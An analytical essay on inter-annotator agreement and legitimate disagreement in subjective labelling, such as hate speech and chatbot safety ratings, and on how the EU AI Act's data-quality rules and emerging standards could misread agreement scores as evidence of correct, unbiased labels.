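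Whether a team should want such differences in its data depends on its purpose. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply the single view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Teams that never choose get data that is unreliable both as a survey of opinion and as a record of how one rule applies.

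Röttger and colleagues tested how much the choice affects agreement. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The tweets came from the 2017 collection from which classifiers had learned to flag African American English.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
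| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because annotators were assigned to groups at random, the large difference in kappa is unlikely to mean that one group was better or more careful. The group with the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as the group that gave personal opinions, so its members probably relied on their own views. An auditor who saw only the kappas of 0.20 and 0.78 might reject one dataset and accept the other, although each could be sound for the question its annotators were asked.

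In prescriptive labelling, low agreement is a reason to act, because either annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. But Röttger and colleagues argue that in descriptive labelling, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well the annotators worked or how good the dataset is.

In prescriptive labelling, someone has to choose the view that the guidelines set out. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing that view down, because outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. They also warn that if marginalised people take no part in the choice, it can ignore their views. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline applies to each item, a link that most projects lose. With that record, an auditor who rejected one rule could find the labels that depended on it.

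Annotators who faithfully follow different definitions of the same term can give different labels. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 people in the United States rate news articles for four types of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each type, participants received a definition based on one of three concepts from the research literature. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. The effect was modest, with the choice of concept explaining about 4% of the variation in these ratings and about 1% or less for gender, political and context bias. But two datasets labelled for linguistic bias may measure somewhat different things, and an agreement score within either would not show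 this.

People with the same definition also disagreed a good deal. Alpha was 0.39 overall, ranging from 0.56 for political bias to 0.11 for gender bias. Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason, since only five participants failed an attention check and all five passed on a second try. Longer definitions hardly helped, with an alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.35 for short ones. The detailed guidelines in the hate speech experiment worked far better, perhaps because they told annotators how to decide, while the longer bias definitions only explained and illustrated the same concept. The six-point scale also gave people more ways to disagree than a choice between two labels.

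### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

If annotators differ only through carelessness, the ratings of a large group should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with pairs of sentences from five existing datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a sliding scale how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was true. After removing unreliable annotators and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

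For every pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what random errors around one true answer would produce. The other could combine several bell curves, one for each cluster of opinion. They then compared how well the two models predicted the ten ratings.

In about 20% of the pairs, the more flexible model found a second cluster that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the unseen ratings better, so the clusters were not accidents of the sample. In one of the split pairs, raters disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force. An average rating for such a pair can fall between the two clusters, at a value that few people chose. The second clusters remained even though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski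 had removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's, a step that favours consensus.

Most pairs had a single cluster, but the study shows that collecting more ratings would not settle the judgments for a sizeable minority. More context didn't settle them either. In a second experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw only two words to 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a whole paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase. But tiredness should scatter ratings at random, whereas the evidence of separate clusters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

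Some disagreement is between social groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for similar numbers across racial, ethnic and age groups, and had every rater judge every conversation. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most projects.

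About 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Agreement differed significantly between racial and ethnic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a reliability score, and white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. A provider that preferred the most consistent group of annotators could therefore get a different panel by changing the statistic.

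Safety experts at the company had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority vote was "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts were not necessarily right, but the majority vote differed this much from their judgment even though the panel was large and diverse. A provider's choice between the two would change about a third of the labels.

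The conversations were deliberately provocative, so ordinary ones would probably produce less disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design.

### How a majority vote removes a minority's view

A majority vote can hide a difference between groups even when every annotator is careful. Suppose that 30% of a large pool of annotators belong to a minority group. For one particular item, 80% of the minority and 20% of the other annotators think it is harmful. The share of the whole pool that finds it harmful is

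0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

If a team draws five annotators at random, the majority vote is "harmless" whenever no more than two of them call the item harmful. The probability of this is

0.62⁵ + 5 × 0.38 × 0.62⁴ + 10 × 0.38² × 0.62³ ≈ 0.72

The item therefore gets the label "harmless" about 72% of the time, although four fifths of the minority group find it harmful. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes this outcome more likely. With 101 of them, the vote would be "harmless" about 99% of the time.

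Two randomly chosen annotators would agree on this item only 53% of the time, so a team with an agreement target has a reason to change its panel. The next table compares three ways of choosing the five annotators.

| Where the five annotators come from | Chance that two of them agree | Chance that the vote is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 53% | 72% |
| The majority group only | 68% | 94% |
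| The minority group only | 68% | 6% |

Recruiting annotators only from the majority group raises agreement and makes the minority's view even less likely to appear in the final label. Agreement rises by exactly the same amount if all the annotators come from the minority group, but the label is the opposite. A team that saw only the improved agreement could not tell which group the annotators came from.

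Filtering annotators can unintentionally have the same effect. Suppose the team tests its annotators on ten items of this kind, uses the majority's label of "harmless" as the reference, and keeps everyone who matches it at least six times. If people judge each item independently, about 97% of the majority group will pass, compared with fewer than 1% of the minority group.

Filtering out items with low agreement also changes the mix of labels. If the team keeps only the items on which at least four of the five annotators agree, it will discard more than half of the items of this kind, and the share labelled "harmless" will rise from 72% to 84%. A provider that took the AI Act's phrase "free of errors" to require near-unanimous labels would have a reason to filter this way (see "What the EU AI Act requires of labelled data").

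The majority vote then affects how accurate the finished system appears. If the reference label is "harmless", a filter that passes the item counts as correct, even though 38% of the pool and 80% of the minority group would object to that decision.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated the size of this gap in real datasets. To avoid counting slips as opinions, they first estimated how often annotators contradict themselves, using the datasets in which the same person had labeled an item more than once. From this they estimated the label each annotator would give most often if they judged the item repeatedly. They then compared a classifier's decisions with these stable opinions instead of with one majority label per item.

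Researchers had reported scores of up to 0.95 on a widely used toxicity task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gordon and colleagues found that even a hypothetical classifier that reproduced every majority label would score only 0.73 against the annotators' stable opinions. Scoring against stable opinions made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures. Majority labels are therefore a reasonable basis for testing an object detector, but they can make a toxicity filter look far more acceptable to the public than it is.

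### Ways to keep disagreement in the data

The easiest alternative is to keep every annotator's label instead of only the final one. Plank urges teams to publish these labels, even if only for part of a dataset, along with any information about the annotators that they can release responsibly. Anyone with this data can calculate a different aggregate or check whether one group of annotators was regularly outvoted.

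A team can also train a model on the distribution of labels. In the invented example from the beginning, two of three annotators found "Lovely goal, you absolute idiot" offensive. A majority vote records this as 1, whereas a "soft label" records it as 0.67. During training, the model predicts a probability p, and the training procedure tries to minimise

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where q is the label. This quantity is smallest when p equals q. For the item that 38% of the pool finds harmful, a majority label of "harmless" pushes the prediction towards 0, while an accurate soft label pushes it towards 0.38. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that models trained on single labels do not learn this by themselves. The probabilities from such models were a poor match for the range of human judgments, even on items where the models predicted the most common label correctly.

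Soft labels are imprecise when few people label each item. For a true share of 38%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five annotators and still about 5 points with 104. Soft labels also omit who disagreed. A soft label of 0.38 could mean that 38% of every group finds the item harmful, or that 80% of one group and 20% of another do. Evidence that soft labels improve accuracy was mixed when Plank reviewed it. Learning directly from individual labels had worked better for images than for text. But discarding disputed items can make a model worse.

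Some researchers therefore try to predict how each annotator would label an item. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions. For one task, annotators rated how close two questions were in meaning on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the four annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, would suggest mild similarity, which none of them reported.

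The next table compares the best system's error on each dataset with that of a baseline that always predicted the most frequent label. The error measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Number of annotators | Baseline error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Similar questions | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
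| Whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

Systems did best on the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled everything and explained their answers. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. The best systems all used information about annotators. Examples of a person's earlier labels helped the overall winner a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, with a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. A person's demographic group is therefore at best a rough guide to how that person will judge.

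Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore shows that models can learn the habits of people whose labels they have seen, but not that they can predict the views of new users, as a deployed system would need to do.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, turn such individual predictions into a decision. The operator decides the makeup of a jury, for example by reserving some seats for women or members of a minority group. A model that has learned each annotator's labeling habits then fills the seats with suitable annotators and predicts their votes. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries and reports the typical result and how the jurors split.

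The composition of the jury can determine the outcome. For the item that 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority find harmful, about 65% of five-person juries with two minority members would call it harmless. With three minority members, about 65% would call it harmful. The method does not show which composition is fair, but the operator has to choose one openly, whereas in a majority vote the composition depends on who happened to sign up for the work.

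### Carelessness, right answers and the need to decide

A provider could pass off its annotators' mistakes as a diversity of views. Röttger and colleagues concede that in descriptive labelling it is hard to tell a different belief from an error. A provider that attributes low agreement to legitimate disagreement should therefore have to support that explanation with checks that don't depend on agreement between annotators. For example, Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, both of which can be detected without deciding which conversations are unsafe.

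Explanations can serve the same purpose. For VariErr NLI, the source of the competition's data on whether one statement follows from another, four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a reason for each label. In a second round, they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons supported its label. If annotators reject their own earlier label, it was probably a slip. If a label still seems reasonable to people who chose a different one, that is good evidence that both labels are defensible. The second round required 7,732 judgments, so a provider might do it only for a sample of disputed items.

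Some questions do have right answers, however much annotators disagree about them. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences such as "she began the book", in which the reader has to supply an action such as reading. Crowdworkers disagreed about what followed from such sentences, apparently because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario. The paper argues that recording their disagreement would not help, since usually only one of the labels is correct. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), however, argues that differences between annotators, items and contexts produce disagreement even in tasks that seem objective. To tell whether disagreement is error, a team has to look at what the annotators disagree about, not just at the type of task.

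Disagreement over labels for African American English probably reflects both misunderstanding and different standards of politeness. Annotators who take "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult have misunderstood the sentence, and speakers of the dialect can correct them. Annotators who understand it but dislike the word "ass" are applying a stricter standard of politeness. Their label is legitimate if the team asked for personal reactions, but wrong if the team asked whether the post insults anyone. Treating the misunderstanding as a valid perspective would leave label bias in the data.

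Finally, a deployed system usually has to make one decision. A platform, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues point out that even a model that perfectly predicts the distribution of opinions will make decisions that many users reject. The need for a single decision is a good reason to combine opinions at some point, but not necessarily when creating the dataset. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend passing the uncertainty on, so that each application can handle likely disagreements in its own way.

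A majority vote in effect sets the threshold at 50% for every later use. If the data instead records the share of annotators who found each item harmful, such as 38%, a children's service could remove anything that at least a quarter found harmful, a general forum could remove only what at least half did, and either could send close cases to a human moderator. None of these thresholds is correct in itself, but an auditor can ask the provider to justify the one it chose.

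Thomas and colleagues note that low agreement still poses a clear risk where a system needs estimates that hold across different raters and settings. It matters less where a team only wants a few clear examples, say to train new tutors. The items that people from different backgrounds agree on may then be very useful, even if kappa for the whole dataset is low.

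## What the EU AI Act requires of labelled data

A provider with correct and unbiased labels would still need the fourth premise, that data with such labels is fit for purpose in the law's sense. Article 10 of the AI Act, which contains the data requirements, uses different wording. It requires practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" and datasets with certain qualities "in view of the intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends for the system. Some of these qualities have little to do with labels.

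### The current text and when it applies

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, giving providers of high-risk systems more time to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

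The rules do not apply to a system that is on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in 2027 might therefore never have to justify the labels used to build it.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is fair for data quality. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* shows that the Omnibus moved the rule on sensitive personal data to a new Article 4a and adjusted the cross-references, but left the quality requirements in paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 unchanged.

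These requirements cover the data used to train, validate and test a system, or only the test data if developing the system involves no training. Article 10 lists annotation and labelling among the operations that a provider must manage properly, and recital 67, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies the quality criteria to datasets "including the labels". Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties.

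### What a score can show for each duty

The *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Suppose three recruiters label 1,000 CVs as "suitable" or "unsuitable" for a job, and half of all their labels are "suitable". All three agree on 880 CVs and split two to one on the other 120. Fleiss' kappa is 0.84, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

An expert later reviews all the labels and finds that the recruiters unanimously rejected 60 suitable candidates because they didn't recognise the candidates' foreign qualifications. Only 100 of the CVs list foreign qualifications, so the final labels are wrong for 60% of this group. The next table lists what the provider could and could not show with its kappa of 0.84, or with agreement scores in general.

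| Duty in Article 10 | What an agreement score can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Manage annotation, labelling and aggregation appropriately, 2(c) | Whether the recruiters labelled consistently before aggregation | Whether the guidelines were sound, or whose views the majority vote removed |
| State assumptions about what the data measures and represents, 2(d) | A low score may reveal that recruiters understand "suitable" differently | Whether "suitable" reflects ability to do the job or only recruiters' habits |
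| Examine the data for harmful bias, 2(f) | Whether recruiters disagree more about some groups of candidates | Whether they all make the same mistake about one group |
| Detect, prevent and mitigate that bias, 2(g) | Whether recruiters apply a new rule on foreign qualifications consistently | Whether the new rule makes the labels fairer |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, 3 | Nothing | Whether the CVs resemble those the tool will receive |
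| Use data free of errors, as far as possible, 3 | An upper limit on the recruiters' average accuracy | How many of the final labels are wrong |
| Use complete data, as far as possible, 3 | Nothing | Whether the team dropped CVs that were hard to judge |
| Take account of the setting of use, 4 | With a second panel from that setting, whether its members would label the CVs in the same way | With the original panel alone, whether the labels suit another country or occupation |

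Annotator agreement is most useful as evidence for the duty on annotation and labelling. It does not help show that data are relevant, representative or complete, because an agreement score reflects how people labelled the items they received, not how the team chose those items.

A provider might instead rely on the requirement in paragraph 3 that datasets have "the appropriate statistical properties". Kappa is a statistic, but the same sentence specifically includes properties that concern the people on whom the system is meant to be used. In the example, those people are job applicants, while the kappa of 0.84 measures the agreement among three recruiters.

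Paragraph 3 also allows a provider to meet the criteria with a combination of datasets. A second dataset can improve representativeness by supplying the kinds of CV that the first one lacks. But if a different panel labelled each dataset, and the two panels used different definitions of "suitable", each could have a high kappa even though the combined labels were inconsistent. To detect this, the provider would need some CVs that both panels had labelled.

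### What the labels are supposed to measure

The duty in paragraph 2(d) comes closer than any other in Article 10 to addressing validity. The provider's practices must cover "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data is "supposed to measure and represent". Read literally, this requires a provider to state its assumptions but not to test them. On that reading, the provider of the CV tool could comply by writing "we assume that recruiters' judgments reflect suitability for the job".

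That seems too lenient, because paragraph 2 begins by requiring practices appropriate for the intended purpose. Writing down an unexamined assumption is hardly an appropriate way to manage data for a system that influences who gets a job. Still, the Act doesn't prescribe a test, and a provider could reasonably ask how much checking is enough.

The provider also partly controls the answer, because it defines the intended purpose. If the tool's purpose is to predict which candidates a company's recruiters would shortlist, the recruiters' labels are correct almost by definition, including the 60 rejections. Agreement would then be fairly good evidence of quality. If the purpose is to find candidates who would do the job well, the same 60 labels are wrong. The healthcare models that used cost as a measure of medical need had a similar problem.

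Paragraph 2(f) requires the provider to look for bias however narrowly it defines the tool's purpose. A tool that accurately predicted the recruiters' choices would also reproduce their rejection of people with foreign qualifications.

### Which biases count and how a provider may look for them

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes this duty as part of a new obligation to evaluate datasets. Providers do not have to remove every systematic tendency from their labels. A slight preference among recruiters for short CVs is probably outside the duty's scope, but rejecting foreign qualifications may well fall within it, because that could disadvantage applicants of particular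 ethnic origins.

To find such a bias, the provider has to know which labels are wrong and which group each candidate belongs to. An agreement score shows neither. Group membership is often legally sensitive because EU data protection law restricts the processing of special categories of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation.

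Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data "exceptionally", where this is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
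- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The permission already applies, so that providers can look for bias before the other duties begin. The ban on access by other parties makes outside checks harder but need not prevent them. An independent expert could relabel a sample of CVs without receiving any record of the candidates' ethnic origins, and the provider itself could then compare error rates between groups.

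The first condition makes it important not to mistake annotator agreement for a test of bias. If an authority accepted an agreement score as such a test, someone could object that the provider did not need sensitive data, because calculating the score requires none.

Article 4a doesn't specify whose sensitive data it covers, so it could plausibly also allow a provider to record its annotators' ethnic origin to check whether majority votes regularly overrule one group. Without such data, a provider may be unable to tell whether its panel had the problem described in "When disagreement is not error".

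### What "free of errors" can mean

Under paragraph 3, datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the ...". The Act doesn't define an error, which makes little difference for a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth but a great deal for a label such as "suitable".

Suppose the expert also examines the 120 CVs the recruiters disagreed on. In 30 of them, one recruiter had overlooked something and the other two were right. In the other 90, both views were reasonable. The number of errors in the dataset then depends on how a lawyer interprets the word "error".

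| What counts as an error | Number of errors | Which CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement between annotators | 120 | All the CVs on which the recruiters split |
| A final label that breaks the written guidelines | 0 | None, because the majority corrected the 30 oversights and the guidelines did not mention foreign qualifications |
| A final label that is wrong about what the system needs to know | 60 | The suitable candidates whom all three recruiters rejected |
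| A single final label that conceals a reasonable difference of opinion | 90 | The split CVs on which both views were defensible |

An agreement score measures errors directly only on the first reading. An inspector can apply that reading without knowing anything about recruitment, but it counts 90 reasonable differences as errors and misses all 60 wrong rejections. It also gives the provider a reason to delete the 120 disputed CVs. Deleting them would make agreement perfect but raise the share of wrongly rejected candidates from 6% of the dataset to 6.8%. It would also make the data less complete and probably less representative, and the same sentence of the Act requires the data to be complete and representative.

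The second reading suits a task in which annotators apply one rule, and it lets the provider settle legitimate disagreement by choosing a rule and documenting it. But the provider also writes the guidelines, so if following them were enough to make a label correct, a provider could write guidelines under which bad labels count as correct.

The third reading fits the text best. It accounts for the words "in view of the intended purpose" and the duty to state what the data is supposed to measure. It also fits recital 67's aim that high-risk systems should not become a source of discrimination. However, it works only where a label can be wrong. If reasonable experts would still disagree about a candidate after seeing all the evidence, neither "suitable" nor "unsuitable" is an error.

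The fourth reading covers such cases, because a provider that recorded a two-to-one split as a plain "suitable" has stored something less accurate than what the recruiters told it. The word "complete" could support this reading, since the final labels omit some of the votes, but that stretches the word. Standard Intelligence's *Data governance*, a compliance guide, takes completeness to concern the features, population and time period the data covers, which is the more natural meaning. It would also be odd if the Act prohibited majority voting, because paragraph 2(c) lists aggregation among the ordinary operations that a provider must manage. The fourth reading is therefore better as an argument for keeping individual labels than as a general definition of error.

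The sentence is also unclear about which criteria its qualifiers apply to. "To the best extent possible" seems to cover freedom from errors and completeness but not relevance or representativeness, which come before it. "In view of the intended purpose" might cover only "complete" or the whole list. The broader reading makes more sense, because data can hardly be relevant or representative without some use in mind.

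"To the best extent possible" can be read in at least two ways. It could require every check that is technically possible, or every check that is reasonable given its cost and the risk to the people affected. The first reading would be very expensive, because a provider can always pay one more expert to recheck the labels. But a provider that relied only on kappa would struggle to comply even under the second reading. In the example, an expert who rechecked a random sample of 200 CVs would find about 12 of the wrong rejections, at a modest cost for a tool that could affect thousands of applicants.

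Some summaries of the law omit these qualifications. In its non-binding summary of Article 10, the European Commission writes that datasets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors". aai-institute's *Data quality*, an engineering guide to the Act, also lists "free of errors" as a required quality without a qualifier. A provider that relied on either might think the law requires perfect labels and delete disputed items to make its data look perfect.

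No court has yet had to choose between these readings in a dispute with a provider, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

### Who would read the evidence

A provider's evidence goes into its technical documentation. Article 11 requires this to demonstrate that the system complies and to give authorities the information they need to assess it, "in a clear and comprehensive form". The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, and several items could involve labels:

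- **Data and labelling, point 2(d):** where relevant, where the data came from, how the provider selected it, and the labelling procedures.
- **Validation and testing, point 2(g):** the test data, signed test reports, and metrics for accuracy, possible discrimination and compliance with other requirements.
- **Performance, point 3:** the system's accuracy overall and for specific groups of people.
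- **Choice of metrics, point 4:** why the performance metrics are appropriate for this system.

A provider could report an agreement score under the labelling procedures, as useful background, or under point 2(g), as a metric of compliance with Article 10, which is a much stronger claim. Point 4 might not require the provider to defend that choice, since it concerns metrics of the system's performance and not of its data.

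The accuracy figures under point 3 would not reveal the recruiters' shared mistake if the labels in the test data contained it too.

Standard Intelligence sensibly recommends recording agreement rates along with annotators' qualifications, guidelines and pay, and how the team resolved disagreements. It says this is because annotation quality "directly affects label accuracy which directly affects model fairness". This correctly describes how bad labels can do harm, but a reader could easily take it to mean that good agreement rates are evidence of fairness.

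Annex IV requires a description of the labelling procedures but not a copy of each annotator's labels. A provider could therefore submit complete documentation that does not allow anyone to recalculate the agreement score or see which annotators were outvoted. *TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for this documentation, argues that structured records support audits, but they do so only if they contain the information an auditor needs.

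For many high-risk systems, nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system goes on sale. Among the uses listed in Annex III, notified bodies, the independent organisations that check compliance with the Act, currently assess only biometric systems, according to the recitals of the Omnibus. The provider of a CV-sorting tool therefore assesses its own compliance, and the people who commissioned the labels may also decide whether a kappa of 0.84 is good enough.

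Regulated products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, and that assessment includes the data requirements of Article 10. Where that law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it also follows standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

Market surveillance authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market. These authorities are usually national, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider. The AI Office's officials may examine and copy data during an inspection. The Office can also order a provider to keep data and can appoint outside experts, so it could have a sample of labels rechecked.

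Companies that give the AI Office misleading information risk a fine. This might include a provider that reported its kappa without mentioning that it had first deleted the disputed CVs.

Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. For example, an equality body might receive complaints from applicants with foreign qualifications. If the file contains only the labelling guidelines and an agreement score, the body will learn that the recruiters who labelled the data were consistent, but not whether their labels were unfair to these applicants. The market surveillance authority can ask the provider for more, but the provider may no longer have each recruiter's labels.

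### General-purpose models

Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models such as the language models behind chatbots. Providers of those models have a lighter duty under Annex XI. They must document the type and origin of their data and how they curated it (for example, by cleaning and filtering). Where applicable, they must also document how they looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Many of these models are trained partly on annotators' choices between chatbot answers, but the annex doesn't require an agreement score for those choices. If a company further trains a general-purpose model on labelled CVs to build a high-risk system, Article 10 applies to those labels.

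### Whether the law names agreement

Neither Article 10 nor Annex IV mentions kappa, alpha or any other agreement score, and the Omnibus did not add one. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, but the draft it published in May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines will follow to help with compliance.

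The wording of those guidelines could matter even though they will not be binding, because the amended Article 99 requires EU countries to take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement. The Commission must also create a simplified documentation form for smaller companies. If the form had a field for an agreement score but not for an error rate, many of these companies would probably collect only the score.

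### Agreement as a sound practice

Annotator agreement may be legally relevant even though the Act doesn't name it, since Article 10 doesn't name any other statistic for labels either. Paragraph 2 is mostly about practices, so a provider can argue that compliance depends on how carefully it worked, not on whether every label is correct. On this view, measuring agreement is an established way to check whether annotators understood the guidelines. A provider that measured it, investigated the disagreements and improved the guidelines would have managed its labelling responsibly, even if some errors shared by the annotators remain.

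This argument is strong for paragraph 2(c). Nobody can guarantee that labels contain no shared error, and nobody could comply with a rule that penalised every undetected mistake. The argument also suits the limited resources of small companies. The amended Article 17 makes a provider's quality management system (its procedures for ensuring compliance) proportionate to the size of its organisation, though the provider must still be as rigorous as compliance requires.

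But a provider cannot meet the other duties in paragraph 2 by measuring agreement, because it must also examine its assumptions, look for bias and identify gaps in the data. Paragraph 3 sets requirements for the datasets themselves. A provider whose "appropriate" practices could not reveal an error shared by all its annotators would find it hard to say it had removed errors to the best extent possible.

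If the law is mainly about practices, the score matters less than what the provider did with it. Suppose one company reports a kappa of 0.84 and nothing else. Another company reports 0.62, shows that most disagreements concerned foreign qualifications, and explains how it consulted a specialist, changed the guidelines and relabelled the affected CVs. The second company has much better evidence of sound data governance, although an inspector who compared only the scores would prefer the first company.

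## How standards and official guidance could misread agreement

An inspector is most likely to judge two companies by their agreement scores alone if an official standard requires the score. The EU's standards on data quality and bias are not finished, so their requirements are still undecided. But a European technical report and a Spanish government guide already show how a measure of consistency can replace a measure of correctness.

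### From a legal duty to a number

Article 10 of the AI Act requires data to be free of errors as far as possible, which an inspector can't measure directly. A technical standard can make this duty checkable. Its drafters choose a property of the data to represent the duty, such as label quality, and a way to measure it. They may also set a minimum value. The provider then does the calculation and files the result.

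A hypothetical clause for the CV-sorting tool could require at least two people to label each item, with a kappa of 0.80 or higher. The recruiters who unanimously rejected 60 suitable candidates would pass with a kappa of 0.84, while the company that reported 0.62 would fail, even though it traced its disagreements to foreign qualifications and corrected the labels.

Such a clause could carry much more weight than ordinary advice. The European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it can ask the recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards in support of a law. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

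An authority can still try to show that a provider's data breaks the law. But it would be arguing against a text the Commission had approved, and it would need evidence from outside the labels. The provider may never have collected such evidence.

The Commission's review could stop a bad clause before that happens. The Commission plans to assess the standards with its own staff, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Three of the criteria could affect how a standard treats labels:

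- Tests should be reproducible and appropriate, so that companies can demonstrate compliance in an "objectively verifiable manner". Kappa is easily reproducible, since two inspectors with the same labels will calculate the same value. Two experts who recheck the same CVs may differ. But kappa isn't an appropriate test for errors that all the annotators share, so a careful reviewer should still reject it for that purpose.
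- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. This could discourage drafters from requiring qualified annotators or a varied panel. They could get round the difficulty by requiring the dataset to include a record of who labelled it, which is a property of the data.
- A standard should avoid interpreting the law. This is hard to do for labels, because any test for errors has to count something as an error. A minimum kappa would in effect adopt the reading in which every disagreement is an error, the weakest of the four readings described in "What the EU AI Act requires of labelled data".

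The Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. A reviewer might treat a badly chosen agreement score as a failure to meet Article 10, or only as a technical choice that belongs to the drafters.

EU countries and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. But they would object to a minimum kappa only if someone noticed that it measures agreement rather than data quality.

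### What is public about the European standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards for high-risk systems. Two of its projects directly concern labelled data.

The first, prEN 18283, concerns bias. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English draft dated November 2026 (*Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, 2026). According to the public abstract, the standard will define measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias in any data used to build or assess a system. The abstract doesn't mention labelling or annotator agreement.

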